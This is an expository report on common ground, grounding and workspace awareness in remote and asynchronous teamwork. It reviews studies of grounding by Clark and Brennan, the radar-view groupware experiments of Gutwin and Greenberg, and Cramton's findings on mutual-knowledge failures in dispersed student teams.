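# Workspace Awareness and Lost Common Ground in Remote and Asynchronous Collaboration

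## What does it mean for collaborators to share common ground?

Common ground is what people in a joint activity all know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. The philosopher Paul Grice brought the term into the study of language in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). The psychologist Herbert Clark later made it the basis of a general account of how people do things together, from holding a conversation to playing a duet. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how groups work through computers, have both used and disputed that account.

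People who work side by side renew their common ground all day with little effort, because they see and hear each other. Remote work, which people do in different places, takes some of that away. Asynchronous work, which they do at different times, takes away more. (In synchronous work everyone is at it at once.)

Suppose Ines and Paul are writing a report on a city's bus service in a shared online document. One evening they agree that the main table covers all twelve routes, and Ines goes home. After she leaves, Paul finds out that two of the routes closed in the spring. He deletes them from the table and adjusts the totals, but doesn't leave a note. The next morning, Ines doesn't reread the table because she thinks she knows what is in it, and she spends the morning writing a conclusion about twelve routes. When Paul logs in at noon, he sees that she has worked in the document for hours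 and left his change alone, so he assumes she agrees with it.

Only an all-knowing observer could state what two people's common ground is, and each of them acts on a private belief about it (Clark, 1996, "Common ground," in *Using Language*). Clark imagines holding a shell on a beach and taking it for a snail shell while his son takes it for a conch, each assuming the other sees it the same way. They discover the error only later, when Clark mentions the snail shell and his son asks which snail shell he means. Similarly, at six o'clock it was common ground between Ines and Paul that the table had twelve routes. By noon, Ines still thinks that is common ground, Paul thinks they have settled on ten, and neither has any reason to ask.

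### Knowing, and knowing that the other knows

Grounding is how people check that others have understood what was said or done, well enough for the purpose at hand. If Paul had written "I took out the two closed routes, all right?" and Ines had answered that she would adjust the conclusion, they would have grounded the change. Both sides of the exchange need to be in the open, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on common ground illustrates. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead addresses one email to both, her visit becomes common ground between them.

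Philosophers and researchers who study dispersed teams use "mutual knowledge" differently. Philosophers use it for what each party knows, whether or not they know that the others know it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows it. Once a student says it aloud, each knows that the others know, each knows that the others know that, and so on without end. Philosophers call this "common knowledge". Research on dispersed teams uses "mutual knowledge" for something in between. *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (Cramton, 2001), a study of thirteen teams whose members worked in different places, defines it as knowledge that the parties share and know they share. From here on, this report uses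 Cramton's definition. Mutual knowledge in this sense covers less than common ground, which also includes assumptions, and those can be false.

The endless series is a problem if it is meant to describe what goes on in people's heads. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, counts the statements that two people would have to hold if they went only four levels deep ("we each know", "we each know that we each know", and so on). There are 30, and for a group of ten there are more than 11,000. Clark prefers an alternative from the philosopher David Lewis, which needs only a shared basis, meaning some event or situation *b* that supports the proposition *p*. Then *p* is common ground for a group when everyone in it is aware of *b*, *b* shows each of them that the others are aware of it too, and *b* shows each of them that *p*. The conversation at six o'clock met all three conditions. Paul's deletion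 failed the first, because Ines was not aware of it, even though the altered table was in front of her all morning.

A shared basis also distinguishes real agreement from beliefs that match by luck. In Clark's 1996 chapter, a father and son both believe that the father will be home at six. The father believes it because of a note he left, which the son never read. The son believes it because of a different note that he left himself, which the father never got. Their beliefs match, but neither is justified in thinking that they have agreed. People who work asynchronously can go on for some time with matching beliefs that they haven't agreed on.

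Koschmann objects that the model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges step by step between people, and therefore doubts that it can support an analysis of mutual awareness at the worksite. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* defends the model, arguing that most criticisms stem from the parts of the theory about conversation and leave the broader model of joint action intact. Koschmann's objection has some force for explaining how Ines and Paul came to read the table as they did, but the three conditions are enough to describe what they lost overnight.

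### How the medium changes grounding

Most of the later work here starts from the account of grounding in Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991). They divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Silence is weak evidence, so speakers look for something positive, such as a nod or an "uh huh", steady attention, or a next turn that fits. An answer that fits the question shows that the listener understood it, and nobody has to confirm that evidence in turn. Paul's mistake at noon was to take Ines's morning of work as a fitting next turn, when she had never noticed that there was anything to respond to.

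How much evidence people want that they have been understood depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan's standard, the grounding criterion, is met when both parties believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. People who phoned British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit would have made the call useless. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes a man who emails a colleague to propose lunch. He will want a firm reply if he hates being stood up in public, but will accept less if he plans to be at the restaurant's bar anyway. Two people can also apply different standards to the same thing. In Clark and Brennan's example, a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old understands the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied.

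Checking beyond that standard is wasted effort. Clark and Brennan hold that people try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution to its acceptance, and that what counts as work depends on the medium. They list eight properties, which they call constraints, that a medium may have. The table uses their ratings for face-to-face talk, video and email. The last column applies their definitions to a shared document, which they did not rate.

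| Constraint | Meaning | Talk in a room | Video call | Email | Shared document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both are in the same physical surroundings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives at about the time the other produces | Yes | Yes | No | Only while both have it open |
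| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No | Only while both have it open |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order, with nothing in between | Yes | Yes | No | No: edits land anywhere in the text |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over a message | No | No | Yes | Yes for the current text; for older text only if the program keeps versions |
| Revisability | The sender can revise privately before the other sees it | No | No | Yes | Yes while the other is away |

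By Clark and Brennan's ratings, a video call lacks only copresence, which makes it look very close to being in the same room. But they note that people on video may see each other without seeing what the other is doing or looking at, and for a pair working on a table of bus routes, that may be what matters. Remote work by itself removes only copresence, while asynchronous work removes cotemporality and, in their ratings, simultaneity and sequentiality too. Work can also be asynchronous without being remote, as when two nurses work different shifts on the same ward.

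When a medium lacks one of these properties, some ways of grounding become difficult or impossible. Clark and Brennan name eleven costs of grounding. The sender has to formulate a message and then speak, type or write it, and the receiver has to take it in and understand it. Both bear the other seven costs: starting an exchange, delay, imprecise timing, changing speakers, pointing at or showing things, making mistakes, and repairing them. A long pause can wreck a conversation but goes unnoticed in email. Repair is harder in email because the correction has to wait until somebody notices the mistake and writes back, whereas in a room a puzzled look brings an immediate correction. Careful senders therefore put more effort into formulating their emails.

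Clark and Brennan apply this framework to a 1984 experiment by Cohen, in which tutors told students how to assemble a pump, some by telephone and others by keyboard. On the telephone, tutors usually had the student find a part first ("there's a little plastic blue cap"), waited for a yes, and only then said where it went. At the keyboard, they put the identification and the instruction into one message. Changing speakers takes more effort at a keyboard than on the telephone, so people at a keyboard do more in each turn and check less often. Clark and Brennan also expect more misunderstandings at the keyboard, but they report no count of them. They don't measure any of the eleven costs either, so the framework is better at explaining a difference between media after the fact than at predicting its size.

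Email suits some tasks better than meeting does. In a study of working groups that Clark and Brennan cite, people preferred to meet for negotiating and reaching consensus, but preferred email for scheduling, assigning tasks and reporting progress. For those tasks, a record that people can look up later is worth more than a quick reaction.

Clark and Brennan observe that when an email gets no answer, the sender can't tell whether the recipient never received it, didn't read it, chose not to respond, or didn't understand it. An edit to a shared document leaves even more uncertainty, because it isn't addressed to anyone. Ines can't tell that Paul's deletion is meant for her. Least effort also raises a difficulty that Clark and Brennan do not discuss. Two people in conversation can each see roughly how much effort the other is making. Paul, working alone at nine in the evening, can see that a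 note will take him a minute to write, but he can't see that Ines will lose a morning without it, so he can easily mistake his own least effort for the least effort of both.

### From missed actions to wrong assumptions

Overnight, Ines lost track of what Paul was doing, which is a lapse in workspace awareness, the up-to-the-moment understanding of another person's interaction with a shared workspace. She also lost track of what he assumed, which is a gap in their common ground.

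The link between them is clearest in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which extends Clark's work on conversation to teams. Klein and colleagues stress that people have to keep testing and repairing common ground. Following Clark, they divide it into three parts: what the parties bring with them, the public events of the activity so far, and its current state. The last two depend on knowing what has happened. Ines's record of events stopped at six in the evening. From it she worked out a current state (a table of twelve routes), and from that state she worked out what Paul must be assuming. Each step was sensible given the one before, and she could not have discovered from her reasoning alone that the record was old. She then wrote the conclusion. Paul drew his own inference from seeing her at work, and from then on each was wrong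 about the other.

Klein and colleagues also describe a case in which two people caught the gap in time. Two anaesthetists were looking after a patient during brain surgery, and the senior one left during a quiet phase to check on another case. The patient's heart rate fell. The resident who had stayed treated it and paged him, and the rate then rose too high. As the senior anaesthetist came back in, he looked at the monitors and remarked that the heart was racing. The resident briefly answered that this was better than its being too slow. From the reply, he learned about the earlier drop, which the monitors alone did not make plain, and the two could start working out why it had happened. He had a display of the patient's current state, a colleague who had seen what led up to it, and an easy way to check his reading aloud. Of these, Ines had the display, in the form of the table, but did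 not look at it.

People can also make different assumptions while seeing everything the others do. Cramton, drawing on earlier communication research, says that people learn what others know from direct experience of them and their surroundings, from interaction, and from the categories they belong to, as when a passenger assumes that a cab driver knows the way to the airport. When these sources provide too little information, people speak and listen on the basis of their own information and wrongly assume that the other person is using the same information. Klein and colleagues take an example from Cohen and Levesque. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he is supposed to follow Alice's car. An intermediary made the arrangement, and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it. When she turns down a string of side streets, he may decide that she is lost and stop following, and she may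 then circle back to look for him. Although he can see her car the whole way, he can't tell whether her route is deliberate or a mistake because he doesn't know whether she agreed to lead him.

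## How do people side by side keep track of each other's work?

If Ines had stayed in the office that evening, at the desk across from Paul, she would probably have found out about the two closed routes without a note. She might have heard him groan at the bus company's website, or seen him deleting rows from the table they had just settled, and asked why. In *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg (2001) describe what a colleague in that position notices, how the information reaches her, and how she uses it. They wrote for designers who wanted to restore some of this information in groupware, which is software that several people use together. They drew on other researchers' studies of cockpits, control rooms and design meetings, and on their own observations of people working at tables.

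They define workspace awareness narrowly, as knowledge of how other people interact with the workspace, so knowing what the workspace contains is not enough. If Ines had reread the table the next morning, she would have known that it listed ten routes, but not that Paul had cut two, or when, or why. The definition also covers only the shared task. They treat knowing who is in the building and free to talk, and knowing whose turn it is to speak, as separate kinds of awareness.

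### What people keep track of

Gutwin and Greenberg list sixteen elements of workspace awareness, ten about the present and six about the past.

| | Now | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Presence: is anyone here? Identity: who is it? Authorship: who is doing that? | Presence history: who was here, and when? |
| What | Action: what are they doing? Intention: what goal is it part of? Artifact: what object are they working on? | Action history: what has a person been doing? |
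| Where | Location: where are they working? Gaze: where are they looking? View: what can they see? Reach: what can they change? | Location history: where has a person been? |
| When | | Event history: when did that happen? |
| How | | Action history: how did that operation happen? Artifact history: how did this object come to be in this state? |

Some of these distinctions hardly matter at a table, where two people can see and touch much the same things. On a screen, someone may be able to move an object outside the part of the document she has open, so her reach exceeds her view. A program doesn't have to show all sixteen elements. Gutwin and Greenberg advise designers to consider how closely people are working together, which determines how much detail they need, and how often each element changes. If everyone always keeps to one part of the workspace, a display of their locations adds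 nothing. The elements in the right-hand column matter most to people who come back after time away.

People keep this knowledge current through a loop that the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in 1976 and Gutwin and Greenberg adopted. A person's knowledge directs where she looks, and what she finds changes that knowledge, which then directs her next look. For example, a pilot who expects another aircraft becomes more sensitive to small variations in the view ahead, and so is more likely to spot it. Gutwin and Greenberg add action to the loop, because people also change their surroundings by acting on what they know.

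This perception-action cycle explains why Ines's mistake lasted all morning. She didn't look at the table because of what she believed about it, so the belief went uncorrected. When people share a room, other people's movements and noises can interrupt this cycle.

The idea of workspace awareness comes from research on situation awareness, which began with military pilots and concerns how people keep up with a fast-changing environment. Mica Endsley's 1995 account, which Gutwin and Greenberg use, divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. A fighter pilot may lose track because more information arrives than he can take in, whereas two people sorting slides on a table can easily take in everything they need. They lose track only when they do the same job through software that transmits too little of that information.

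### Watching, noticing changes and listening

Information about a colleague's work comes from the colleague's body, from the objects the colleague handles, and from talk and gesture.

The term "consequential communication", which refers to the information people get from watching someone work, comes from a study of airline crews. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the person acting as just doing a job, and whether the action informs anyone depends on the observer's attention and skill. For example, a passenger who sees the driver repeatedly glance at the mirror can guess that another car is close behind. Inaction can be informative too. Segal searched 35,151 reports that aircrew had voluntarily filed with a NASA safety database and found 424 relevant to the subject. In one, a pilot noticed that the captain, a diabetic, had become unresponsive,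 and told him to eat.

Another report describes what happens when a crew member misses an action. During a takeoff, the captain was watching a light aircraft ahead while the first officer reset the stabiliser, the surface on the tail that keeps the nose from pitching up or down. The new setting triggered a warning horn. The captain, who hadn't seen the change, misunderstood the horn and began to cut power. The other two crew members had followed the first officer's action, so they knew why the horn had sounded and told the captain it was too late to stop. Crews choose whether to file these reports, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often such things happen.

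Segal also measured how 24 airline pilots watched each other in a NASA simulator. They flew in pairs with a paper checklist, a manual electronic checklist, or a partly automated electronic one. The pilot who wasn't flying ran the checklist. In crews with an electronic checklist, over half of the time the flying pilot spent looking at the other pilot's display was while the other pilot was operating it. In nine of the twelve crews, a touch on the display led to a look from the other pilot more often than chance would predict.

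In the 1994 report, the looks took up only a few per cent of the flight, and the half is a share of that looking. Gutwin and Greenberg quote Segal for a figure of over 60%, in words that make it sound like a share of all the pilots' time. Segal concludes that the pilots wanted to see their colleague handling the display, as well as what was on it. The timing fits that, but a display's contents also change when somebody touches it, so a pilot who cared only about the contents would look at the same moments.

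Movement makes a coworker's actions hard to miss. Donald Norman describes a captain reaching across the cockpit to the first officer's side to lower the landing-gear lever, an example that Gutwin and Greenberg borrow. The first officer sees the motion without paying conscious attention, and both pilots then know that the captain has lowered the gear. If the captain lowered the gear with a small switch at their elbow, the first officer would have no such movement to notice.

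Feedthrough is what an object's changes reveal about the person who changed it. The snip of scissors is feedback to the person cutting and feedthrough to everyone nearby. An observer who can see both the person and the object gets feedthrough together with consequential communication, but feedthrough can also work alone. Gutwin and Greenberg saw this at Calgary airport, where they spent about four hours with the controllers. The departures controller there can't follow everything the arrivals controller does, but can infer what the colleague has been doing when an aircraft's status on the screen changes from "approaching" to "landed". Paul's shortened table was also feedthrough, but Ines, unlike the controller, had no habit of checking that part of the display for changes, and a table with ten rows doesn't show that it used to have twelve.

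One form of intentional communication is telling someone directly what you are doing. Gutwin and Greenberg saw this mainly when somebody asked or when a group was dividing up the work. People learned more by listening to talk that was not meant specifically for them. Navigation teams on navy ships, for example, speak over an open circuit, and Edwin Hutchins found that senior members listen in to check on junior ones while others listen to learn.

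People also comment aloud on their own work. Christian Heath and Paul Luff called these remarks "outlouds" in their 1995 study of a City of London dealing room. Dealers addressed them to nobody in particular, which interrupted colleagues less than telling each one directly would have. In the London Underground control rooms that Heath and Luff studied in 1992, controllers mostly talked to themselves, cursing or singing snatches of songs, and the others in the room still picked up what was going on. Pairs whom Gutwin and Greenberg asked to lay out a newspaper made more explicit remarks, such as "I'm going to cut this article."

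### What people use it for

Colleagues who share a task work closely together only some of the time. In a 1992 study of people editing a document together, Dourish and Bellotti saw them move continually between more or less independent work and close joint attention to a single item. The moves were unpredictable and depended on knowing the state of the rest of the group, so a program can't schedule them. Gutwin and Greenberg call this use of awareness the management of coupling, where coupling is the degree to which people are working together. Heath and Luff's dealers were good at it, timing a remark to arrive just as a colleague finished writing a ticket or swallowed a mouthful of lunch.

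Awareness also shortens talk, which is where it overlaps most with grounding. If Paul can see which part of the table Ines has open, he can ask "does this one still run?" instead of naming the route and the row. Gutwin and Greenberg transcribed a puzzle session in which two partners discussed "this thing" and "that thing" for several turns, and nobody could follow the words without seeing the pieces they held up. Visible actions can also replace an answer. In an example from Clark, Ben directs Charlotte as she centres a candlestick ("farther, a little more, right there"), and each small push shows him whether she has understood. This only works if the speaker knows what the listener can see, and that knowledge is part of their common ground.

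Awareness lets people coordinate their actions without discussing them. John Tang filmed designers around a shared drawing surface and saw their hands getting out of one another's way in what he called coordinated dances. Other researchers found that software locks, which stop two people from changing an object at once, become less necessary when each can see what the other is using. People can also prepare for a colleague's next action. Regional air traffic controllers hand each flight over to Calgary once it comes within 35 miles, and the Calgary controller has to acknowledge the handover with the cursor on the aircraft's icon. Calgary's controllers often put the cursor there as soon as the aircraft appears at the edge of the screen, before the regional controller has offered the handover.

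To help a colleague, people need to know how far that colleague has got. In one of Gutwin and Greenberg's tasks, two people built the plan of a cathedral from pieces of cardboard. One of them found a triangular piece that the other still needed, reached over and put it in place for her. To do that without being asked, he had to know what she was building and which pieces she was missing.

### What software leaves out

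Gutwin and Greenberg give three reasons why people lose much of this awareness when they move into a shared program. Keyboards, mice and screens capture and reproduce only a fraction of what people in a room see and hear. Working on a computer also produces less information, since deleting a row takes one silent keystroke wherever the row is. And many programs don't display even the information they have.

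The last of these was often a choice. *From Technically Possible to Socially Natural Groupware* (Greenberg and Gutwin, 1998) describes XSketch, a shared drawing program from 1990 that did not send a line to the other person's screen until it was finished, apparently to save network traffic. Another early system showed the drawing as it grew but gave people no way to point at it. Its designers had treated a drawing surface as a place to store drawings. But in Tang's study of eight short design sessions around large sheets of paper, listing and drawing to store information made up only about a quarter of what happened on the paper. About 35% of all actions were gestures, and more than one person was using the paper at once for between 45% and 68% of the activity around the table.

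The first shared programs gave everyone an identical view, so no one could scroll to another part of the work without moving everyone else's view too. Greenberg and Gutwin built such a program and eventually decided it was too limited for serious use. When programs let each person scroll separately, people could work independently but could no longer see where the others were, what they were doing or what they were pointing at.

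Their main remedy was a radar view, a small map of the whole workspace in a corner of the screen. It shows a rectangle around the part each person has open and a tiny pointer for each person's cursor. Gutwin, Roseman and Greenberg (1996) had compared several such aids, including a scrollbar that marked everyone's position and a button for glancing at a partner's view. The miniature maps were useful for tasks that involve moving objects around. The first versions were view-only, and people had trouble acting on what they saw, so the designers later let users point at and move objects within the map.

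### Does it help to see where a partner is?

Gutwin and Greenberg (1998) tested the idea in an experiment reported in *Effects of Awareness Support on Groupware Usability*. A longer report from the same year, *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support on the Usability of Real-Time Distributed Groupware*, describes it in full. Twenty pairs built pipelines in a workspace four times as wide and four times as high as the screen, with a miniature map to help them. Ten pairs started with a radar view, which showed the partner's rectangle and pointer and showed objects as they moved. The other ten started with a plain overview, which left out the partner's rectangle and pointer and updated an object's position only after someone had put it down. After three tasks, the pairs switched maps and did three more. Partners sat in the same room and could see and hear each other but not each other's screens,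 so the experiment separated the effect of losing information about a partner's work in the workspace from the other effects of being apart.

In the Follow task, one partner had a paper plan of ten joints to weld and had to lead the other, who had no plan, to each joint. In the Copy task, one partner had a picture of a structure, and the two had to build identical copies of it from stockpiles at opposite ends of the workspace. In the Direct task, a director with a plan talked the partner through adding six pieces. The director could not move around the workspace and saw it only through the miniature. The table shows the averages for the first round.

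| Task | Time, radar | Time, overview | Words, radar | Words, overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3.2 min | 4.6 min | 99 | 221 |
| Copy | 3.4 min | 3.1 min | 129 | 73 |
| Direct | 3.2 min | 4.4 min | 224 | 281 |

The word counts include only words people used to give directions or identify pieces. Pairs with the radar took 30% less time on Follow and 27% less on Direct. On Follow they also used less than half as many words. The other differences in the table were not statistically significant, including those on Copy, where pairs with the plain overview did slightly better.

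The recordings suggest why. On the Follow task, pairs with the overview had to describe places among many similar pipes, and some confused left and right. With the radar, the welder could move his own rectangle until it lay on top of his partner's. On the Direct task, the radar changed the kind of directions people gave more than the number of words. The director could see where the partner was and say "left, stop, up, stop". Such directions were easy to say and hard to misunderstand, but not short. Directors could also catch a wrong turn while the partner was still making it. With the overview, the partner's best signal was to drop a piece of pipe and ask whether that was the place. Partners often picked the piece up again and moved on, and a director who took the old position for the current one could go wrong from there, much as Ines did with her memory of the table.

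The Copy task shows that extra information helps only if people use it. People with the overview could show their partner a piece by dropping it somewhere visible, which worked nearly as well as dragging it across the radar. Several pairs with the radar described pieces in words anyway. One leader said, "I keep forgetting that we can both see the same radar view," and then began dragging the pieces instead.

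The result for Follow times is weaker than it looks. Gutwin and Greenberg used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, for the two tasks that came out as they had predicted, and a two-tailed test for Copy, which did not. Because they were making three comparisons, they required p to be below 0.0167. On a two-tailed test, the Direct times would still pass, but the Follow times, with p at about 0.02, would not. The fall in words on Follow is large enough to pass either way. The second-round results also favour the radar. Pairs that went from the overview to the radar got faster on all three tasks, as one would expect with practice. Pairs that went the other way got slower despite the practice, by about forty seconds on Follow and thirty on Direct.

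After each task, the participants rated how hard it had been. The ratings tended to favour the radar on Follow and Direct, but none of the twelve comparisons reached significance. After using both maps, all 38 people who answered preferred the radar. Gutwin and Greenberg attribute the lack of significant differences in the ratings to the questionnaire, since people had nothing to compare their first map with. If they are right, pairs with the plain overview used more than twice as many words as the radar pairs to find their way around on the Follow task, without clearly feeling that anything was missing.

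The experiment was a fairly easy test for the radar because Gutwin and Greenberg designed the tasks to depend on knowing where a partner was. In the Direct task, the miniature was the director's only view of the work. They say they had to constrain the tasks to detect any difference, because groups adapt so readily to poor tools. They expect smaller gains in ordinary work, where only some activities require knowing a partner's location.

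### Where the framework stops, and Schmidt's objection

Gutwin and Greenberg limit their claims to groups of two to five people working at the same time on a medium-sized flat surface, mostly making or arranging things. Their evidence is informal. They watched most of their groups do invented tasks in a laboratory, sometimes joined in, and made only two visits to real workplaces, the control centre and a student newspaper. Their framework lists the information people use but not how useful each kind is. Making information available also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices it or interprets it correctly.

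Gutwin and Greenberg also leave out the future, on the grounds that people can perceive the present and the past but have to infer what comes next. An earlier list, in Cockburn, Greenberg and colleagues' *From Awareness to TeamRooms, GroupWeb and TurboTurtle* (1995), had separate elements for what others would do next and what they needed *me* to do next. Even the later list doesn't fully exclude the future. It counts intention among the present elements, and where Gutwin and Greenberg match elements to displays, they gloss it as "What is she going to do?" They have practical reasons to leave predictions to the user, but a collaborator who keeps track of everything in the table may still not know what her partner expects of her, as happened to Alice and Bob on the drive home.

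In *The Problem with 'Awareness'* (2002), Kjeld Schmidt argued that researchers used the word for so many different things that it no longer had a clear meaning, and that they kept adding adjectives (general, peripheral, workspace) to make up for it. In his view, people in a control room actively monitor one another and make parts of their own work visible to others, and they do both skilfully because they know the job. He did not see awareness as a kind of information they take in separately from their work.

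Gutwin and Greenberg can answer the first complaint fairly well, because they define what people are aware of and distinguish this awareness from other kinds. Their elements are better understood as a checklist for designers than as parts of a single mental state, and the changes between the two versions of the list support that reading. The perception-action cycle partly answers the second complaint, since it describes people who go looking for information.

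The framework explains less about the person being observed, who chooses what to make visible. It separates what people mean to communicate from what they give off unintentionally, and the controllers in Heath and Luff's study don't fit either description well. A controller who swears at his screen in a shared control room may be talking to himself or may want the others to know that a train is late, and a colleague can act on it without deciding which. He can also choose when and how loudly to swear, whereas a radar view shows every movement of a user's pointer.

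## Why do teams in different places misread each other?

Gutwin and Greenberg's pairs couldn't see each other's screens, but they sat in the same room, so a puzzled partner could ask. Cramton studied thirteen teams of six graduate students who couldn't ask most of their teammates in person. Each team had two students from George Mason University in Virginia, where she taught, two from Texas Christian University, and two from Canada, Australia or Portugal. They had seven weeks to plan a business that would use the internet, write up the plan, and build an online shop or a presentation for investors. They could not travel to meet, and they worked mostly by email, with a few online chats and phone calls.

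Cramton collected 1,649 emails, printouts of most of the chats, and 26 papers in which the George Mason students analysed what had happened in their teams. She first found a great deal of conflict in the records. Hostile coalitions formed in seven teams. In five of those, students at two sites turned against the pair at the third, and some refused to send them parts of the work or to put their names on it. For each episode of conflict, frustration or confusion, Cramton then reconstructed which messages every member had at the time, even checking whether the sender had typed the addresses correctly. She found that the people involved had often been working from different information without realising it. The episodes fell into five recurring types, each a failure of mutual knowledge.

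### Five failures

Students often failed to tell their partners about their circumstances. In Team 26, the Texas pair wanted to hold an online chat, but the George Mason pair refused because they thought a phone call would be more efficient. The Texas students' information systems course graded them on using chat tools, while the George Mason students' organisational behaviour course did not. Nobody mentioned this difference, and the George Mason pair continued to think the request was just a preference. Telling partners didn't always help. A member of Team 6 warned the others that she would be away over spring break, but they kept sending her requests for immediate action while she was gone.

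Information also reached some team members but not others. The Portuguese pair in Team 11 were the first to write to their team, but they got two of the four addresses wrong. Five days passed before one of the George Mason students found the message, and by then both American pairs were complaining that the Portuguese were silent. Cramton found no sign that the student ever forwarded it. Later, the Americans discussed a proposal from Lisa, one of the Portuguese students, in emails they did not copy to her. They called her idea creative but too complex for the time available. Lisa saw only that her idea lost the vote.

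Two people can have the same message but differ over which part matters, which Cramton calls a difference in salience. In Team 11, a George Mason student asked a Texas student to change the team's home page, but put the request in a postscript to a four-paragraph email. The Texas student later insisted that he had never heard of it. In Team 18, Anna wanted to make peace after she and her partner had vanished for three days over spring break. She recalled writing that there were misunderstandings to clear up, but her email asked for a chat to "discuss certain aspects from the home page", and the chat never took place. She knew why she was asking, and probably remembered the reason as part of the message.

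Some members also got information faster than others, because some students could read email at any hour and others only on campus. Near the end of Team 5's fifth and last online chat, an American remarked that the Australian pair always seemed to be "25 minutes behind the discussion", perhaps because of slow transmission. Cramton could not confirm this from the transcripts, but found it credible because the telephone lines to Australia were often overloaded. If the American was right, an answer that the Australians sent at once would have reached the others after they had changed the subject, and the Australians would have seen unrelated remarks follow everything they wrote.

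Silence caused problems in every team. Over the seven weeks, it variously meant agreement, strong disagreement, indifference, a trip out of town, a technical fault, or that nobody had noticed the question. A member of Team 21 blamed his partners' missed chats on "unwillingness to work". In fact, the Americans thought the time difference with Portugal was six hours when it was five, so the Portuguese arrived at the agreed time and found nobody there. The confusion lasted for four chats over two weeks.

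Cramton judged how serious each failure was in each team. The table converts her percentages into numbers of teams and includes technical problems, such as server outages and files that would not open elsewhere.

| Problem | Serious | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context not communicated or remembered | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Unevenly distributed information | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Differences in salience | 3 | 6 | 4 |
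| Differences in speed of access | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Uncertain meaning of silence | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Technical problems | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Only Team 6 avoided the uneven distribution of information. Its members saw the danger early, worked hard to keep everyone informed, and exchanged 217 emails, more than any other team. They got on well, but their grades were middling, and members later suggested that their wish for harmony had kept them from examining the business idea closely enough.

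### One quarrel, message by message

The trouble in Team 30 began when a George Mason student put somebody from another team on his mailing list and left out his own teammate Don. He was receiving Don's emails, so he had no reason to suspect that Don wasn't receiving his.

| Event | To the George Mason student | To Don |
|---|---|---|
| The student sends six detailed emails to his list | He has kept the whole team informed | Nothing has come from this teammate |
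| He spends several hours looking into chat sites and proposes one | He has done useful work for everyone | Nobody has proposed a site |
| Within hours, Don proposes a different site and assumes that the team will meet there | Don has ignored his proposal | Don has made the first proposal |
| The student writes to check Don's address | He has given Don the benefit of the doubt | An idle teammate has finally sent one short note |
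| Don doesn't reply | Don has snubbed him again | Cramton gives no reason |

Don's column is Cramton's inference from the emails, since she does not quote an account by Don. The person who was getting the messages by mistake never said so, though a one-line message might have ended the confusion.

The student eventually corrected his list and offered to send Don the earlier messages. By then he had every fact he needed to see that Don could not have ignored his proposal. But in the paper he wrote after the project, he still described a power struggle and blamed Don's conduct on resentment. The assignment had told students to do their best to see events from their teammates' side and to use the emails as a resource.

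Correcting the list took one edit, but to correct his opinion of Don, he would have had to reread weeks of messages and work out how each had looked to someone who didn't have the others. Cramton saw a mistaken opinion persist in Team 37 too, where a student in Canada was the second person to write to her team. The George Mason pair apparently never got her message and complained that no one had heard from the Canadians. At least one of the Texans had received it but did not correct them, and the Canadians kept a reputation for tardiness until the end.

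### From missing information to blame

Cramton uses attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour, to explain why people in this position blame each other. A personal attribution explains what Don did by his character (he is resentful), while a situational attribution explains it by his circumstances (he never got the message). Earlier research had found that people who don't know about someone's situation tend to make personal attributions, and that people with a lot on their minds make them more often.

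Remote teams create both conditions. A student can tell that the partner beside her has a cold or an exam tomorrow, but she knows only what a partner in Texas writes to her. Cramton, Orvis and Wilson called this "situation invisibility" in the title of a 2007 paper. The student also has to keep in mind the holidays, deadlines and time zones of three sites and weigh several possible reasons for every unanswered email, which takes much more effort than deciding that someone is lazy.

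Delay makes this worse. While people wait for an answer, they keep guessing at the reason for the delay, and their guesses may grow harsher. Some then press their demands harder, which provokes a strong reaction at the other end. Cramton compares them to a person who turns the hot water up too far because the shower is slow to respond.

The psychologist Rolv Blakar and his colleagues deliberately created a similar situation in experiments that Cramton summarises. They gave two members of a family maps of a city. One map had a route marked with arrows, and its holder had to describe the route so that the other could follow it. The researchers had secretly made the maps differ in important places, so the pair could not succeed. They then studied how people explained the failure. Some blamed themselves or their partner ("You give damned bad explanations!"), and others began to question the maps.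 The researchers suggested that those who looked to the situation tended to resolve the conflict better, because it led them to change how they were communicating. When the explanations were destructive, people stopped cooperating.

In Blakar's task the maps were at fault, so a situational explanation was always right, but remote colleagues sometimes do shirk. Some of Cramton's students sent no first message to their team for up to three weeks, and often said later that they had been taking midterm exams or finishing another project. These commitments explain why they did no work on the project, but they could still have sent a short message saying they were busy. Cramton thinks it didn't occur to them that their partners might be in a different position. She noticed that relationships went better when busy members explained their constraints right away.

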